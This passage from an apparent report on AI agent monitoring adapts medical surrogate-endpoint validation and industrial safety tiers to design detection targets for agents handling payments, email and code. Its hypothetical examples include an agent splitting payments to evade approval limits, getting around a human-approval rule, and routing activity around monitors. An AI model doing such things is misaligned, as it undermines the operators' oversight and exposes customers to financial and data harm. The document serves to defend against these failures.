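Some surrogates work, such as blood pressure. Patients can't feel the effect of lowering high blood pressure, but Ellenberg (1993) notes in *Surrogate endpoints* that trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. New blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to be shown to lower blood pressure.

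The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports what happened with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, over an average of 10 months:

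| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. The groups did not differ in non-lethal events, including fainting, repeat heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms that the patient survived, so monitoring only these more common events would have given no warning of the increase in deaths.

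According to the 1991 report, the mechanism was unknown. In *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, Lane and Tinker (2017) mention one suggestion, that the drugs slowed the heart's electrical signal, making it easier for the signal to circle back and start a new abnormal rhythm. If so, the drugs had a harmful effect that counting extra beats did not measure.

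A monitor could have a similar side effect. Suppose the invented company installs one that detects bad merges within a minute. The monitor needs a login that can change every database, and the company stores that login where the agent can find it. Time-to-detect improves, but the agent can now get into payroll. A monitor without side effects might still speed up the detection of merging errors alone, which would improve the metric but leave serious harm unchanged.

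#### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, gives the four conditions that researchers usually check. For a new monitor, they would be:

1. The monitor reduces serious harm.
2. The monitor reduces time-to-detect.
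3. Shorter times-to-detect go with less serious harm.
4. Once time-to-detect is known, knowing which monitor an operator used adds nothing to the forecast of harm.

The last condition is the most demanding. In symbols, with *T* for serious harm, *S* for time-to-detect and *Z* for the choice of monitor:

risk of *T* given *S* and *Z* = risk of *T* given *S* alone

The monitor with the exposed login fails this condition because operators who use it face more danger than other operators with the same time-to-detect. The CAST drugs already fail the first condition.

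*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* criticises the criteria as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few treatments act through a single measurable route. The criteria are also hard to apply when serious harm is rare. The first condition requires a trial large enough to measure serious harm directly, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A small study can appear to meet the fourth condition just because it has too little data to detect a difference.

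Later methods estimate how good a surrogate is, usually by combining many trials. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes two levels at which a surrogate can work. Among individual patients, those with better surrogate values do better, while across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the real outcome more. Only the trial-level evidence supports using the surrogate to judge a new treatment.

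For AI agents, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude that a faster monitor will reduce harm because incidents detected sooner did less harm. Those incidents may have been easier ones. Perhaps 20 trials of different monitors would provide better evidence, by showing whether the monitors that cut time-to-detect the most also cut harm the most. The trials could also reveal what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts any improvement in the real outcome.

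### Prediction beyond exposure and permissions

An operator already knows how much its agents do and what they have permission to do, and both should help to forecast serious harm. A detection metric is useful as a forecast only if it improves on predictions made from those two facts alone.

Suppose 100 operators let their agents move money and 100 do not. Each year, 10% of the first group and 1% of the second have a serious incident. Detection is slow at 80 operators in the first group and 20 in the second, perhaps because payment systems are harder to monitor. Within each group, detection speed makes no difference to the risk. We would then expect 8.2 serious incidents a year among the 100 slow operators and 2.8 among the 100 fast ones. Slow detection would appear to nearly triple the risk, even though it doesn't help predict incidents once we know whether an operator's agents can move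 money.

Cardiologists face this problem whenever someone proposes a new blood test for heart disease. *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American Heart Association, sets out questions for a new risk marker. Is it associated with later disease in people who were healthy when researchers measured it? How well does it rank people by risk? Among people with a predicted risk of 5%, do about 5% get the disease? Does it improve on the standard risk calculators, including for people whose data wasn't used to build the model?

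Researchers could test a detection metric for AI agents by making two forecasts of serious incidents for each operator, one from exposure and permissions alone and one that also includes the metric, then comparing both with what happens. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs at least ten events for each quantity it includes, so a model with exposure, permissions and the metric would need about 30 serious incidents.

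Better prediction may still have no practical use. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* makes this point about medical markers, and it also applies to detection metrics. If the company would keep the payroll permission check whatever the forecast, a slightly better forecast wouldn't change its decision.

### How many serious incidents would a study need?

At 20,000 runs a month, the invented company's agent completes 240,000 runs in a year. Suppose none of them causes a serious incident. The "rule of three" gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

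(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A year without a serious incident is compatible with an average of up to three a year, which here is one per 80,000 runs. The yearly limit is the same however many runs the company does, and it assumes the company would have noticed every serious incident. To rule out an average above one per decade, the company would need 30 years without a serious incident, or data from 30 similar companies that each went a year without one.

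NASA's space shuttle program shows that a record without disasters can be misleading. Foam often broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and engineers gradually came to accept this as normal. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports such strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Sixty-five harmless strikes would still be compatible with a 4.6% chance that the next one causes a disaster. In 2003, a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

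Comparing two groups takes far more data. Suppose researchers follow two equally exposed groups of operators, and fast detection really does halve the rate of serious incidents. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist. The numbers of incidents in the two groups, *a* and *b*, then have to satisfy:

1/*a* + 1/*b* = (ln 2 ÷ 2.8)²

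The 2.8 comes from the chosen power and error rate. Since *a* is twice *b*, the study needs about 49 serious incidents in the slow group and 25 in the fast one. If slow operators average one serious incident every 20 months, as in the payroll example, each group needs about 82 operators for a year. If they average one per decade, each group needs 490. To detect a 20% reduction instead of a halving, the study would need about 355 incidents in the slow group and 284 in the fast one.

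These figures hold only if incidents are independent, which they often won't be. They also explain why the industrial studies described earlier had such uncertain results.

### Pooling across operators

Operators can collect data on more incidents by combining their records. Aviation learned the value of sharing such information from an accident. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their instructions for approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but according to the National Academy of Engineering there was no established way to warn TWA's. The accident led to a national reporting system for aviation.

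Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators at another plant temporarily misread the signals from a stuck-open valve, and nobody outside that plant heard about it.

Sharing warnings is easier than building a statistical dataset, which needs common definitions and a measure of exposure from every operator. Companies may also be reluctant to take part. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a record of a known precursor can increase a company's legal liability if an accident follows. One answer is to have a public body collect the data, as the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics does for offshore oil and gas equipment (*Precursor Safety Data Publications*).

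The main weakness of pooling is that operators differ. Those with good records may be more willing to share them, and a pool that mixes payroll agents with research assistants could produce the misleading comparison described above. Failures are also related among operators that use the same model. If 40 of 50 serious incidents in a pool come from one faulty model update, the pool contains closer to 11 independent events than 50.

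When a new model replaces the old one, some of the pooled data becomes outdated. But many operators usually adopt a model at about the same time, so together they can learn about it in a few months, while a single operator might see no serious incidents before the next replacement.

### Grading precursors

Another approach is to weight each precursor by its chance of becoming a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since soon after the Three Mile Island accident. Its method is a more detailed version of the weighting Norway uses for offshore leaks.

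The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant owners must report certain events, and screeners discard about 85% of the reports. Analysts assess the rest using a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage the plant's reactor core. They mark the equipment that failed as failed in the model, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If something set off the event, such as a power cut, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If instead a safeguard was broken for a while, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period.

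An event normally counts as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor at one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one at one in 1,000. When a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply in July 2024, the analysts put the chance at 4 in a million. For the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found severe damage to the reactor vessel's lid in 2002, it was 6 in 1,000, as much risk as 1,500 events like the one in Texas.

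As in Norway, a few severe events can dominate the result. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

#### A payroll example

The invented company could grade its own precursors in the same way. In the earlier payroll example, the agent worked around payment limits 0.5 times a month, and barriers stopped 90% of the workarounds. Suppose the barriers are a program that misses half of all split payments and an accountant who misses a fifth of what the program lets through. The company can then expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 serious incidents a month.

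Now the program breaks for 30 days, and for 5 of those days the accountant is on holiday:

| Period | Workarounds expected | Share that gets through | Serious incidents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days with only the accountant | 0.42 | 20% | 0.083 |
| 5 days with neither | 0.083 | 100% | 0.083 |
| Total | 0.5 | | 0.17 |

The month was more than three times as dangerous as usual, and five days accounted for half of the danger. There may well have been no incidents, in which case an incident log would be empty and the average time-to-detect would not change. The NRC's analysts specifically look for overlaps like this one.

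The method's main weakness is its dependence on the model behind the probabilities. Nuclear analysts have a detailed model of each plant, but most of these models leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant. No US commercial reactor has had core damage since Three Mile Island, so nobody can check the probabilities directly against accidents. For AI agents, the probabilities would be much closer to guesses. The National Academy of Engineering warned that for new technologies, it may be impossible even to define precisely which precursors to report.

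The payroll calculation also assumes that the accountant is as likely to miss a payment that fooled the program as any other. This may be badly wrong for AI monitors, some of which accepted the same faulty argument as Mythos 5. Precursor data can help check the assumption. If 18% of split payments get past both barriers instead of the expected 10%, the barriers tend to fail together and the real danger is nearly twice the estimate.

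A new model can also make the estimates out of date, since it may work around far more or far fewer limits than the old one. The accountant's miss rate may change less, although a new model might be better at disguising a payment.

A simpler alternative is to rank failures by severity without estimating their probabilities. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts one such method, failure mode and effects analysis, to sort AI agents' failures automatically. However, ranks cannot be added together to estimate how many disasters to expect.

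### Seeded exercises

An operator can measure how well its monitor detects serious incidents without waiting for real ones. It can plant test events, as in the survival-curve example, and count the ones the monitor misses.

Hospital software for ordering medicines offers a precedent for testing detection without waiting for patients to be harmed. The software can warn a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with an allergy. The National Academy of Engineering reports that the Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large buyers of health care, asked hospitals to demonstrate in a test that their software would catch at least half of common, serious prescribing errors.

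By the rule of three, if a monitor catches all 60 planted attempts at payroll theft, its true miss rate for such attempts is probably below 5%. This method is the best suited to changing models because the operator can repeat the test within days of installing a new one. Old results still become outdated, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating monitoring thresholds after every major system change.

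The main weakness of planted events is that they may not resemble real ones. People can only plant failures they have thought of, and an agent or monitor may behave differently if a test looks artificial. Caban describes a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. Caban also describes an airline-booking test in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. A monitor that flags everything would similarly catch every planted theft, so the operator also has to plant harmless events that look suspicious.

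Independent evaluators could make tests of monitors harder to pass by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that such evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether monitors catch harmful behaviour that agents try to hide, and whether agents can route their activity around the monitors. It cites a report from OpenAI that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside its monitoring, but how reassuring that is depends on what the unmonitored traffic contains.

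Even a realistic exercise measures only detection, not how often the agent would attempt a theft on its own or whether the alert would lead anyone to stop the payment.

### A study for an agent operator

The three methods have different weaknesses, so a good study would combine them. For example, a larger hypothetical company has 200 branches, each running its own agent with access to customer records, email and payroll. The company wants to know whether a new, faster monitor reduces serious harm, and whether time-to-detect can predict that harm.

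1. **Fix the definitions.** The company writes down which harms count as serious and starts the clock at the first harmful action. Two reviewers label each incident's severity without seeing how quickly anyone detected it. They practise on old incidents until their agreement, corrected for chance, reaches 0.80.
2. **Record exposure and permissions.** For each branch, the company counts the actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, mass emails and deletions, and lists what the agent has permission to do.
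3. **Assign the monitors at random.** It matches the branches in 100 pairs with similar exposure and permissions. In each pair, a coin toss decides which branch gets the new monitor for six months. The other keeps the old one.
4. **Plant test events.** Every month, it plants 10 test events of each serious kind in each group, along with as many harmless look-alikes. Dummy accounts keep real money and data safe. After six months, each monitor has faced 60 events of each kind. The company records the detection rate, the time-to-detect and the share of events contained before the harm would have happened.
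5. **Count harm independently.** Auditors who don't know which monitor a branch has search ledgers, outgoing mail and backups for serious incidents and precursors. A precursor here is a harmful action that got past the monitor and that only a later safeguard, such as the bank's own check, stopped. The auditors also grade each precursor by its chance of becoming a disaster.
6. **Test the forecast.** At the end of the six months, the company makes two forecasts for each branch, with and without its detection figures, and compares them with the auditors' findings over the following six months.

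The independent audit is essential because a better monitor will find more incidents, so a count based on its alerts could make its branches look more dangerous. Time-to-detect would be no better as the outcome, because speed is what this monitor improves, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that cover only the part of a task that the new tool makes easier.

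If the auditors find about 8 precursors a month in the branches with the old monitor, they will have about 49 after six months, enough for a good chance of detecting a halving of the rate. The company will probably have too few serious incidents to test the same way, but it can add them to a pool shared by a few hundred operators that use the same definitions. Until that pool is large enough, the company will be relying on precursors, which are also a surrogate for disasters but have a much shorter causal path to them than time-to-detect does.

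If possible, the company keeps the same AI model throughout. If it has to change models, it switches both groups on the same day, repeats the planted tests within a week and analyses the two periods separately.

Before the study starts, it also commits in writing to how it will read the results:

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Detection gets faster, and precursors and harm fall | Installs the new monitor everywhere |
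| Detection gets faster, but precursors and harm stay the same | Reports time-to-detect only as a measure of response speed |
| Detection gets faster, but precursors or harm rise | Stops the trial and looks for a side effect, as in CAST |
| Detection figures do not improve the forecast | Judges the danger from exposure, permissions and graded precursors |

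## How can detection targets be tiered by severity?

A company that runs AI agents needs detection targets long before it can learn from a validation study which ones predict serious harm. A single target, such as an average time-to-detect of 30 minutes, would be too slow for a stolen payment and needlessly fast for a badly formatted report. After the Texas City explosion, the US oil industry wrote a standard that sorts events into four tiers, and companies that run agents can use much of it.

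### Four tiers for refineries

In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the industry's trade association and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for measuring process safety. The result was the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, which came out in 2010 and reached its third edition in 2021. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines the top two tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from a centre run by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, covers all four:

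| Tier | What it counts | Example | Where companies report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of greater consequence | 500 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour | Publicly |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | 50 kg of the same gas escapes | Publicly |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | High pressure triggers an automatic shutdown | Mainly inside the company |
| 4 | Operating discipline | Share of safety-critical inspections done on time | Mainly inside the company |

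A release of any material, even steam, is a Tier 1 event if it kills a worker or keeps one off work, kills a member of the public or puts one in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes at least $100,000 of fire or explosion damage. It is also Tier 1 if the amount released within any one hour reaches a threshold, even if no one is hurt. The outdoor threshold is 5 kg for the most toxic gases and 500 kg for flammable ones. Indoor thresholds are a tenth of these, because a building traps the material near people who may struggle to get out. Tier 2 has lower limits, including any recordable injury or $2,500 of damage.

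The threshold quantities make the top tier depend less on luck. A release of 600 kg of flammable gas is still a Tier 1 event if the gas drifts away without catching fire. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then chair of the Chemical Safety Board, said the difference between a recorded leak and a catastrophe is often "merely the lack of an ignition source" (ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* (2012)).

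The tiers exclude accidents unrelated to the process. In CCPS's example, a fall from a ladder at a chemical unit doesn't count unless a chemical release caused it. The standard is therefore a safety triangle for one kind of hazard, which is the version of Heinrich's idea with the best support. CCPS also describes Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events. This is plausible because both involve failures of the same safeguards, but the claim rests on that shared mechanism rather than on a tested forecast.

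Tier 3 includes cases where a safeguard worked, cases where it failed without serious consequences, and unpleasant discoveries. In one of CCPS's examples of such a discovery, workers replacing a rupture disc, which is meant to burst before the pressure gets too high, found that the old one still had its shipping cover on. CCPS recommends considering what a near miss could have caused, as well as what it did cause, when deciding how thoroughly to investigate it. It also notes that near-miss reports often rise when a reporting programme starts, which can be a good sign.

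### How severity weighting works

Tier 1 ranges from small leaks to the Texas City explosion, so the standard also gives each Tier 1 event a severity score. An event can get points in up to five categories, and the score is the total. The table shows the main criteria for four of the categories; the fifth is environmental damage.

| Points | Harm to people | Fire or explosion damage | Amount released, relative to the Tier 1 threshold | Evacuation |
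|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker needs more than first aid | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 times | Under 3 hours |
| 3 | Worker misses days of work | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 times | 3 to 24 hours |
| 9 | One worker dies | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 times | 24 to 48 hours |
| 27 | Several workers die, or one member of the public | $100 million or more | 27 times or more | Over 48 hours |

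Suppose a pipe leaks 2,000 kg of flammable gas outdoors within an hour. One worker misses a week of work, and officials evacuate the neighbours for two hours. The release is four times the threshold, so the event scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points out of a possible 135. Companies then divide by exposure:

severity rate = (total severity points ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

At a refinery with 2,000 full-time workers, who work about 4 million hours a year in total, this event alone gives a severity rate of 0.35. The ordinary Tier 1 rate, which counts events instead of points, would be 0.05. Hours worked are easy to collect but an imperfect measure of exposure to leaks. If the refinery automated half its jobs and had the same leak, both rates would double.

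The American Petroleum Institute cautions that a higher score does not mean a worse event, and that the categories are not meant to be equivalent. Two deaths score the same 27 points as fifteen, so the deaths at Texas City would have scored no more than those in a much smaller explosion. The scores also depend on luck. The 600 kg of gas that drifted away scores 1 point, but it could have scored 27 or more if it had ignited near a crew. Norway's offshore programme and the US nuclear regulator avoid this by weighting each event by its likely consequences.

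### What the Chemical Safety Board praised and criticised

In its first evaluation, the *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called the four tiers a useful framework. It welcomed the requirement to publish Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures and approved of counting contractors, who can make up half the workforce and often work during risky periods such as startups.

Its most serious criticism was that most sites, and perhaps most companies, would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for the counts to mean much statistically, and that the standard did not address this problem. Hopkins had raised the same problem about counting major accidents at a single site.

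Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are more common, but the standard neither defined them uniformly nor firmly required companies to publish them, so nobody could use them to compare sites. The definitions also left out many likely warning signs, such as leaks that stayed below the thresholds because a safety system worked. The Board wanted stronger protection for employees who report near misses. It also objected that the committee that wrote the standard was dominated by industry and had no statisticians or epidemiologists. The union had withdrawn in 2009 to protest the imbalance.

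Ten years later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) closed the matter as an "acceptable alternative action". The Board noted that the third edition had made severity weighting mandatory and added more detail on causes, but that the committee had never become as diverse as the Board wanted. None of the listed improvements gives a single site more events to count. The third edition also moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and dropped moderate acids from Tier 2, which CCPS points out could lower the number of reported events without any less acid escaping.

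### Two measures for each barrier

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, starts from the barriers instead. Its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from which Hopkins took his three types of indicator, recommends monitoring each important barrier in two ways, which it calls "dual assurance". One indicator measures whether staff are doing the work that keeps the barrier reliable, and the other counts the times the barrier failed.

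For the alarms at a chemical storage site, the activity measures are the shares of tests and repairs that staff complete on schedule. The failure measure is the number of alarms that don't work in a test or in use.

Comparing how many tests staff complete with how often alarms fail can also indicate whether the tests are useful. If staff do all the tests but alarms keep failing, the testing programme is probably ineffective. If staff skip tests but alarms rarely fail, the regulator suspects that the company is measuring an activity that doesn't matter much.

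That second conclusion is risky when failures are rare. Suppose a site has 20 alarms, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The site will have no failures in about 67% of years. If skipping tests raised each alarm's chance of failing to 6%, the site would still have no failures in about 29% of years, so one year without failures is weak evidence that the tests are unnecessary.

The guide also says that managers, not the person responsible for the activity, should decide how far an indicator can slip before they step in. When a company combines figures from several sites, the guide suggests marking the company's indicator red if any one site is red, because an average could hide that site.

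AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016) compares standard tiers with measures built around a site's own barriers. Standard tiers let a company compare its sites, but they may miss a hazard that is critical at one of them. Barrier measures fit a site's hazards better but take more work and are hard to compare across sites. A company with an AI agent can use both, with tiers to sort events and paired measures to check the safeguards.

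### Tiers for an agent with email, code and payments

Suppose the invented company lets its agent email customers, change the code of its online shop and pay suppliers. Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how much monitoring such an agent needs. The stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone could undo the failure. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

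In the scheme below, the stakes determine an event's tier:

| Tier | Email | Code | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: greater harm | Private data on 500 or more people reaches outsiders | Permanent loss of customer data, or overcharging of $50,000 or more | $50,000 or more leaves the company's account wrongly |
| 2: lesser harm | Private data on 1 to 499 people reaches outsiders | Overcharging of $1,000 to $49,999 | $1,000 to $49,999 leaves wrongly |
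| 3: challenges to safeguards | A check blocks an email with the customer list attached | The agent gets around a rule that a person must approve its changes | The agent splits a payment to avoid the approval limit, and the accountant stops it |
| 4: operating discipline | Share of the routes for sending email that the check covers | Share of backup tests done on time | Share of planted test payments run on schedule |

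Smaller losses, such as a wrong payment of $200, go in Tier 3, as smaller leaks do in the oil standard. Badly formatted reports and typing errors stay outside the tiers, like falls from ladders at a refinery. The company can still track them, but they should not affect its view of serious risks.

Following the oil industry's example, the company counts how much data or money got out as well as how much harm followed. If the agent emails 600 customers' records to the wrong supplier, that is a Tier 1 event even if the supplier deletes them unread. A $60,000 payment that the bank recovers is also Tier 1. CCPS counts a release as Tier 1 even if a second safeguard, such as a wall around the tank, catches the liquid.

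However, the company should not copy the one-hour window. The window makes sense for gas because a slow leak can disperse before a dangerous cloud forms, but small losses of money accumulate. An agent that wrongly pays out $200 a day would stay under every hourly limit but lose $73,000 in a year. The company therefore adds up all losses with the same cause, however long they take.

An event's tier should also depend on what further harm its cause could do. If the agent sends one customer's invoice to a stranger because of a typing error, the event belongs in Tier 2. But if the cause is a faulty address lookup that the agent also uses for mailings to every customer, the company should investigate the event as urgently as one in Tier 1.

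### Blocking what nobody can undo

Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible actions. This list is a sensible starting point but too broad to use as a blocklist. Deleting a file is reversible if the company has a tested backup, and a polite email to the wrong colleague is irreversible but harmless. The company therefore requires a check only before actions that are both irreversible and capable of serious harm: payments of $1,000 or more, emails that send private data outside the company, and deletions without a tested backup.

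For these actions a target for time-to-detect makes little sense, because the harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. The target should be the share of harmful actions that get past the checks. To set it, managers first decide how often they could tolerate a failure. Suppose they will accept one harmful payment of $1,000 or more getting through every 20 years, and they expect the agent to attempt six a year, the rate in the earlier payroll example. Then:

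highest acceptable miss rate = tolerated failures per year ÷ expected attempts per year = 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.8%

By the rule of three, a single check would have to catch about 360 planted payments in a row to show that it meets this target. Two independent checks could each miss 9% and together let through only 0.8%, and testing each would take about 33 planted payments. But the two checks may tend to miss the same payments, and showing that the pair meets the target without assuming independence would again take about 360 tests.

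The company also needs a limit on false alarms. If 2,000 actions a month need a check and 1% of the harmless ones trigger a false alarm, staff will review about 20 false alarms. Running the same check on all 20,000 of the agent's runs would produce about 200. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitors may overwhelm the people who use them. Reserving the most careful checks for the most dangerous actions helps with both problems.

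Where a check has to go depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can write code could write a script that sends emails, and a check built into its email tool would miss those emails. The company should put the email check on the mail server, which every message has to pass through, and the payment check at the connection to the bank. The agent must not be able to change either check.

Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints, such as blocking an action, depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. Partnership on AI recommends layers of monitoring before an action, during it and across several steps. Monitoring across steps might detect that the agent has opened the customer list, compressed it and given the file a misleading name, even if no rule forbids any of these actions.

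### Containing a growing loss

Some harms build up, so the company can still prevent most of the damage after the agent makes its mistake. Here the target should come from a stated loss. Because harm depends on the total time-to-contain, the latest useful moment for an alert is:

longest acceptable time-to-detect = time for the harm to reach the limit − time needed to contain it

Suppose a faulty code change overcharges the shop's customers by a total of $20 a minute, and the company wants to stop it before the loss reaches Tier 2, which starts at $1,000. The loss will reach $1,000 in 50 minutes. If engineers need 15 minutes to restore the old code, the monitor has 35 minutes to raise the alarm.

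The company should use a pessimistic estimate of response time. If engineers usually take 15 minutes but one response in ten takes 40 minutes or more, then at night or on holidays an alert after 35 minutes will often come too late. Allowing 40 minutes for the response leaves 10 minutes for detection.

During a sale, the same fault might overcharge customers by $100 a minute and reach the limit in 10 minutes. If the engineers need 15 minutes to respond, even immediate detection would be too late. The company could restore the old code automatically within a minute of an alert, which would leave 9 minutes for detection. Otherwise it has to test the agent's changes before they reach customers, or accept a larger loss.

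When harm grows exponentially, raising the limit gives the monitor little extra time. Suppose a faulty setting spreads from one server to others, doubling its reach every 5 minutes. It will reach a limit of 100 servers after about 33 minutes, so if the response takes 15 minutes, the monitor has about 18 minutes to detect the fault. Doubling the limit to 200 servers adds only 5 minutes, whereas doubling the limit for the steady overcharging to $2,000 would add 50.

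A cap on spending can make the speed of detection less important. The agent can make payments below $1,000 without a check, so it could split a large payment into many small ones. If the company caps the total of these payments at $5,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning, it can lose at most $5,000 this way over a weekend, even if nobody notices until Monday. However, the cap will sometimes delay genuine payments.

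### Percentiles for minor errors

For errors that do little harm however long they last, the company needs only a rough check that its monitoring works. It might aim to find 90% of formatting mistakes and failed code tests within one working day. A percentile suits this better than a mean detection time, because one old mistake found in an audit could double the mean. Mistakes that customers report a week later or that an audit finds months later count as missing the target.

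Managers should also expect the monthly figure to vary by chance. If the company has 100 minor errors a month and finds 90% of them within a day on average, the recorded share will usually fall between 84% and 96%, so a month at 87% is not a reason to reorganise the team.

The main targets are then:

| Type of action | How the harm grows | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of $1,000 or more, private data sent outside, deletions without a tested backup | All at once, irreversibly | A check before every action, with a miss rate below 0.8% for payments |
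| Changes to the shop's code | $20 a minute | Containment within 50 minutes |
| Payments under $1,000 | With each payment | A cap of $5,000 per weekend |
| Formatting mistakes and failed code tests | Hardly at all | 90% found within one working day |

Each safeguard also gets a pair of measures, as in the British guide:

| Safeguard | Activity measure | Failure measure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment check | Share of planted payments run on schedule | Harmful payments, real or planted, that got past it |
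| Email check | Share of routes for sending email that staff have tested this month | Emails with private data that got past it |
| Restoring old code | Share of practice runs done on time | Restorations that failed or took longer than 15 minutes |

The managers' summary shows the agent's status as red if any of these safeguards is outside its limit, so quick detection of formatting mistakes can't offset a broken payment check, as it could in an average.

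Checking these targets requires records, but Partnership on AI has found that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. If the company's logs don't include when a code change took effect, it can't tell whether it met the 50-minute target, so it should fix the logs before setting the target.

### Which parts rest on evidence?

The arithmetic is the most reliable part of the scheme. A fault that costs $20 a minute will take 50 minutes to cost $1,000. The inputs may be poor, though. The company can measure how long its engineers take to respond, but the figure of six attempted harmful payments a year is little better than a guess until the agent has been running for some time, and a new model could change it suddenly.

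Research on mines and Dutch workplaces gives reasonable support for separating hazards, since the type of event mattered more than the total number. Some evidence, mainly from the small study of high-energy controls, supports measuring safeguards directly. The simulations of outage data support avoiding the mean. All of this evidence comes from other fields, and nobody has shown that events in Tier 3 or Tier 4 predict serious harm from AI agents.

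The evidence that either industrial scheme prevents disasters is also thin. The Health and Safety Executive reports that companies using its approach felt more assured about their risks and avoided discovering weaknesses through costly incidents, but this relies on the companies' own accounts and has no comparison group. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, warns that lagging indicators will not necessarily predict future accidents and that leading indicators "are also not predictive of the future".

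The dividing lines between tiers are judgements. The 2016 AIChE article put the line for Tier 1 fire damage at $25,000, and it is now $100,000. A fire that causes $50,000 of damage and no other harm is therefore now in a lower tier, though it is just as dangerous. The invented company's limits of $50,000 and 500 people are just as arbitrary, and a small charity might choose much lower ones. The tolerable failure rate is also a judgement, and customers whose data is at risk might not accept the rate the managers choose.

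### Why a legal deadline is not a detection target

Two US state laws set incident-reporting deadlines that a company could mistake for detection targets. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

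These deadlines limit how long a developer can take to report an incident to the government, not how long it can take to discover or stop one. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident begins on 1 March and the developer has no reason to suspect it until 30 April, a report on 2 May meets the deadline, even though the incident went undetected for 60 days. A developer that detected and stopped the same incident within a minute but took five days to report it would miss New York's deadline and meet California's.

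The invented company only uses an agent and does not develop advanced models, so neither deadline would normally apply to it. A developer covered by these laws should track the time from reasonable belief to report separately from its time-to-detect and time-to-contain. A 72-hour target for containment would be far too long, because the fault that overcharges customers by $20 a minute would cost them $86,400 in that time, which is well into Tier 1.

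## What happens when a detection metric becomes a target?

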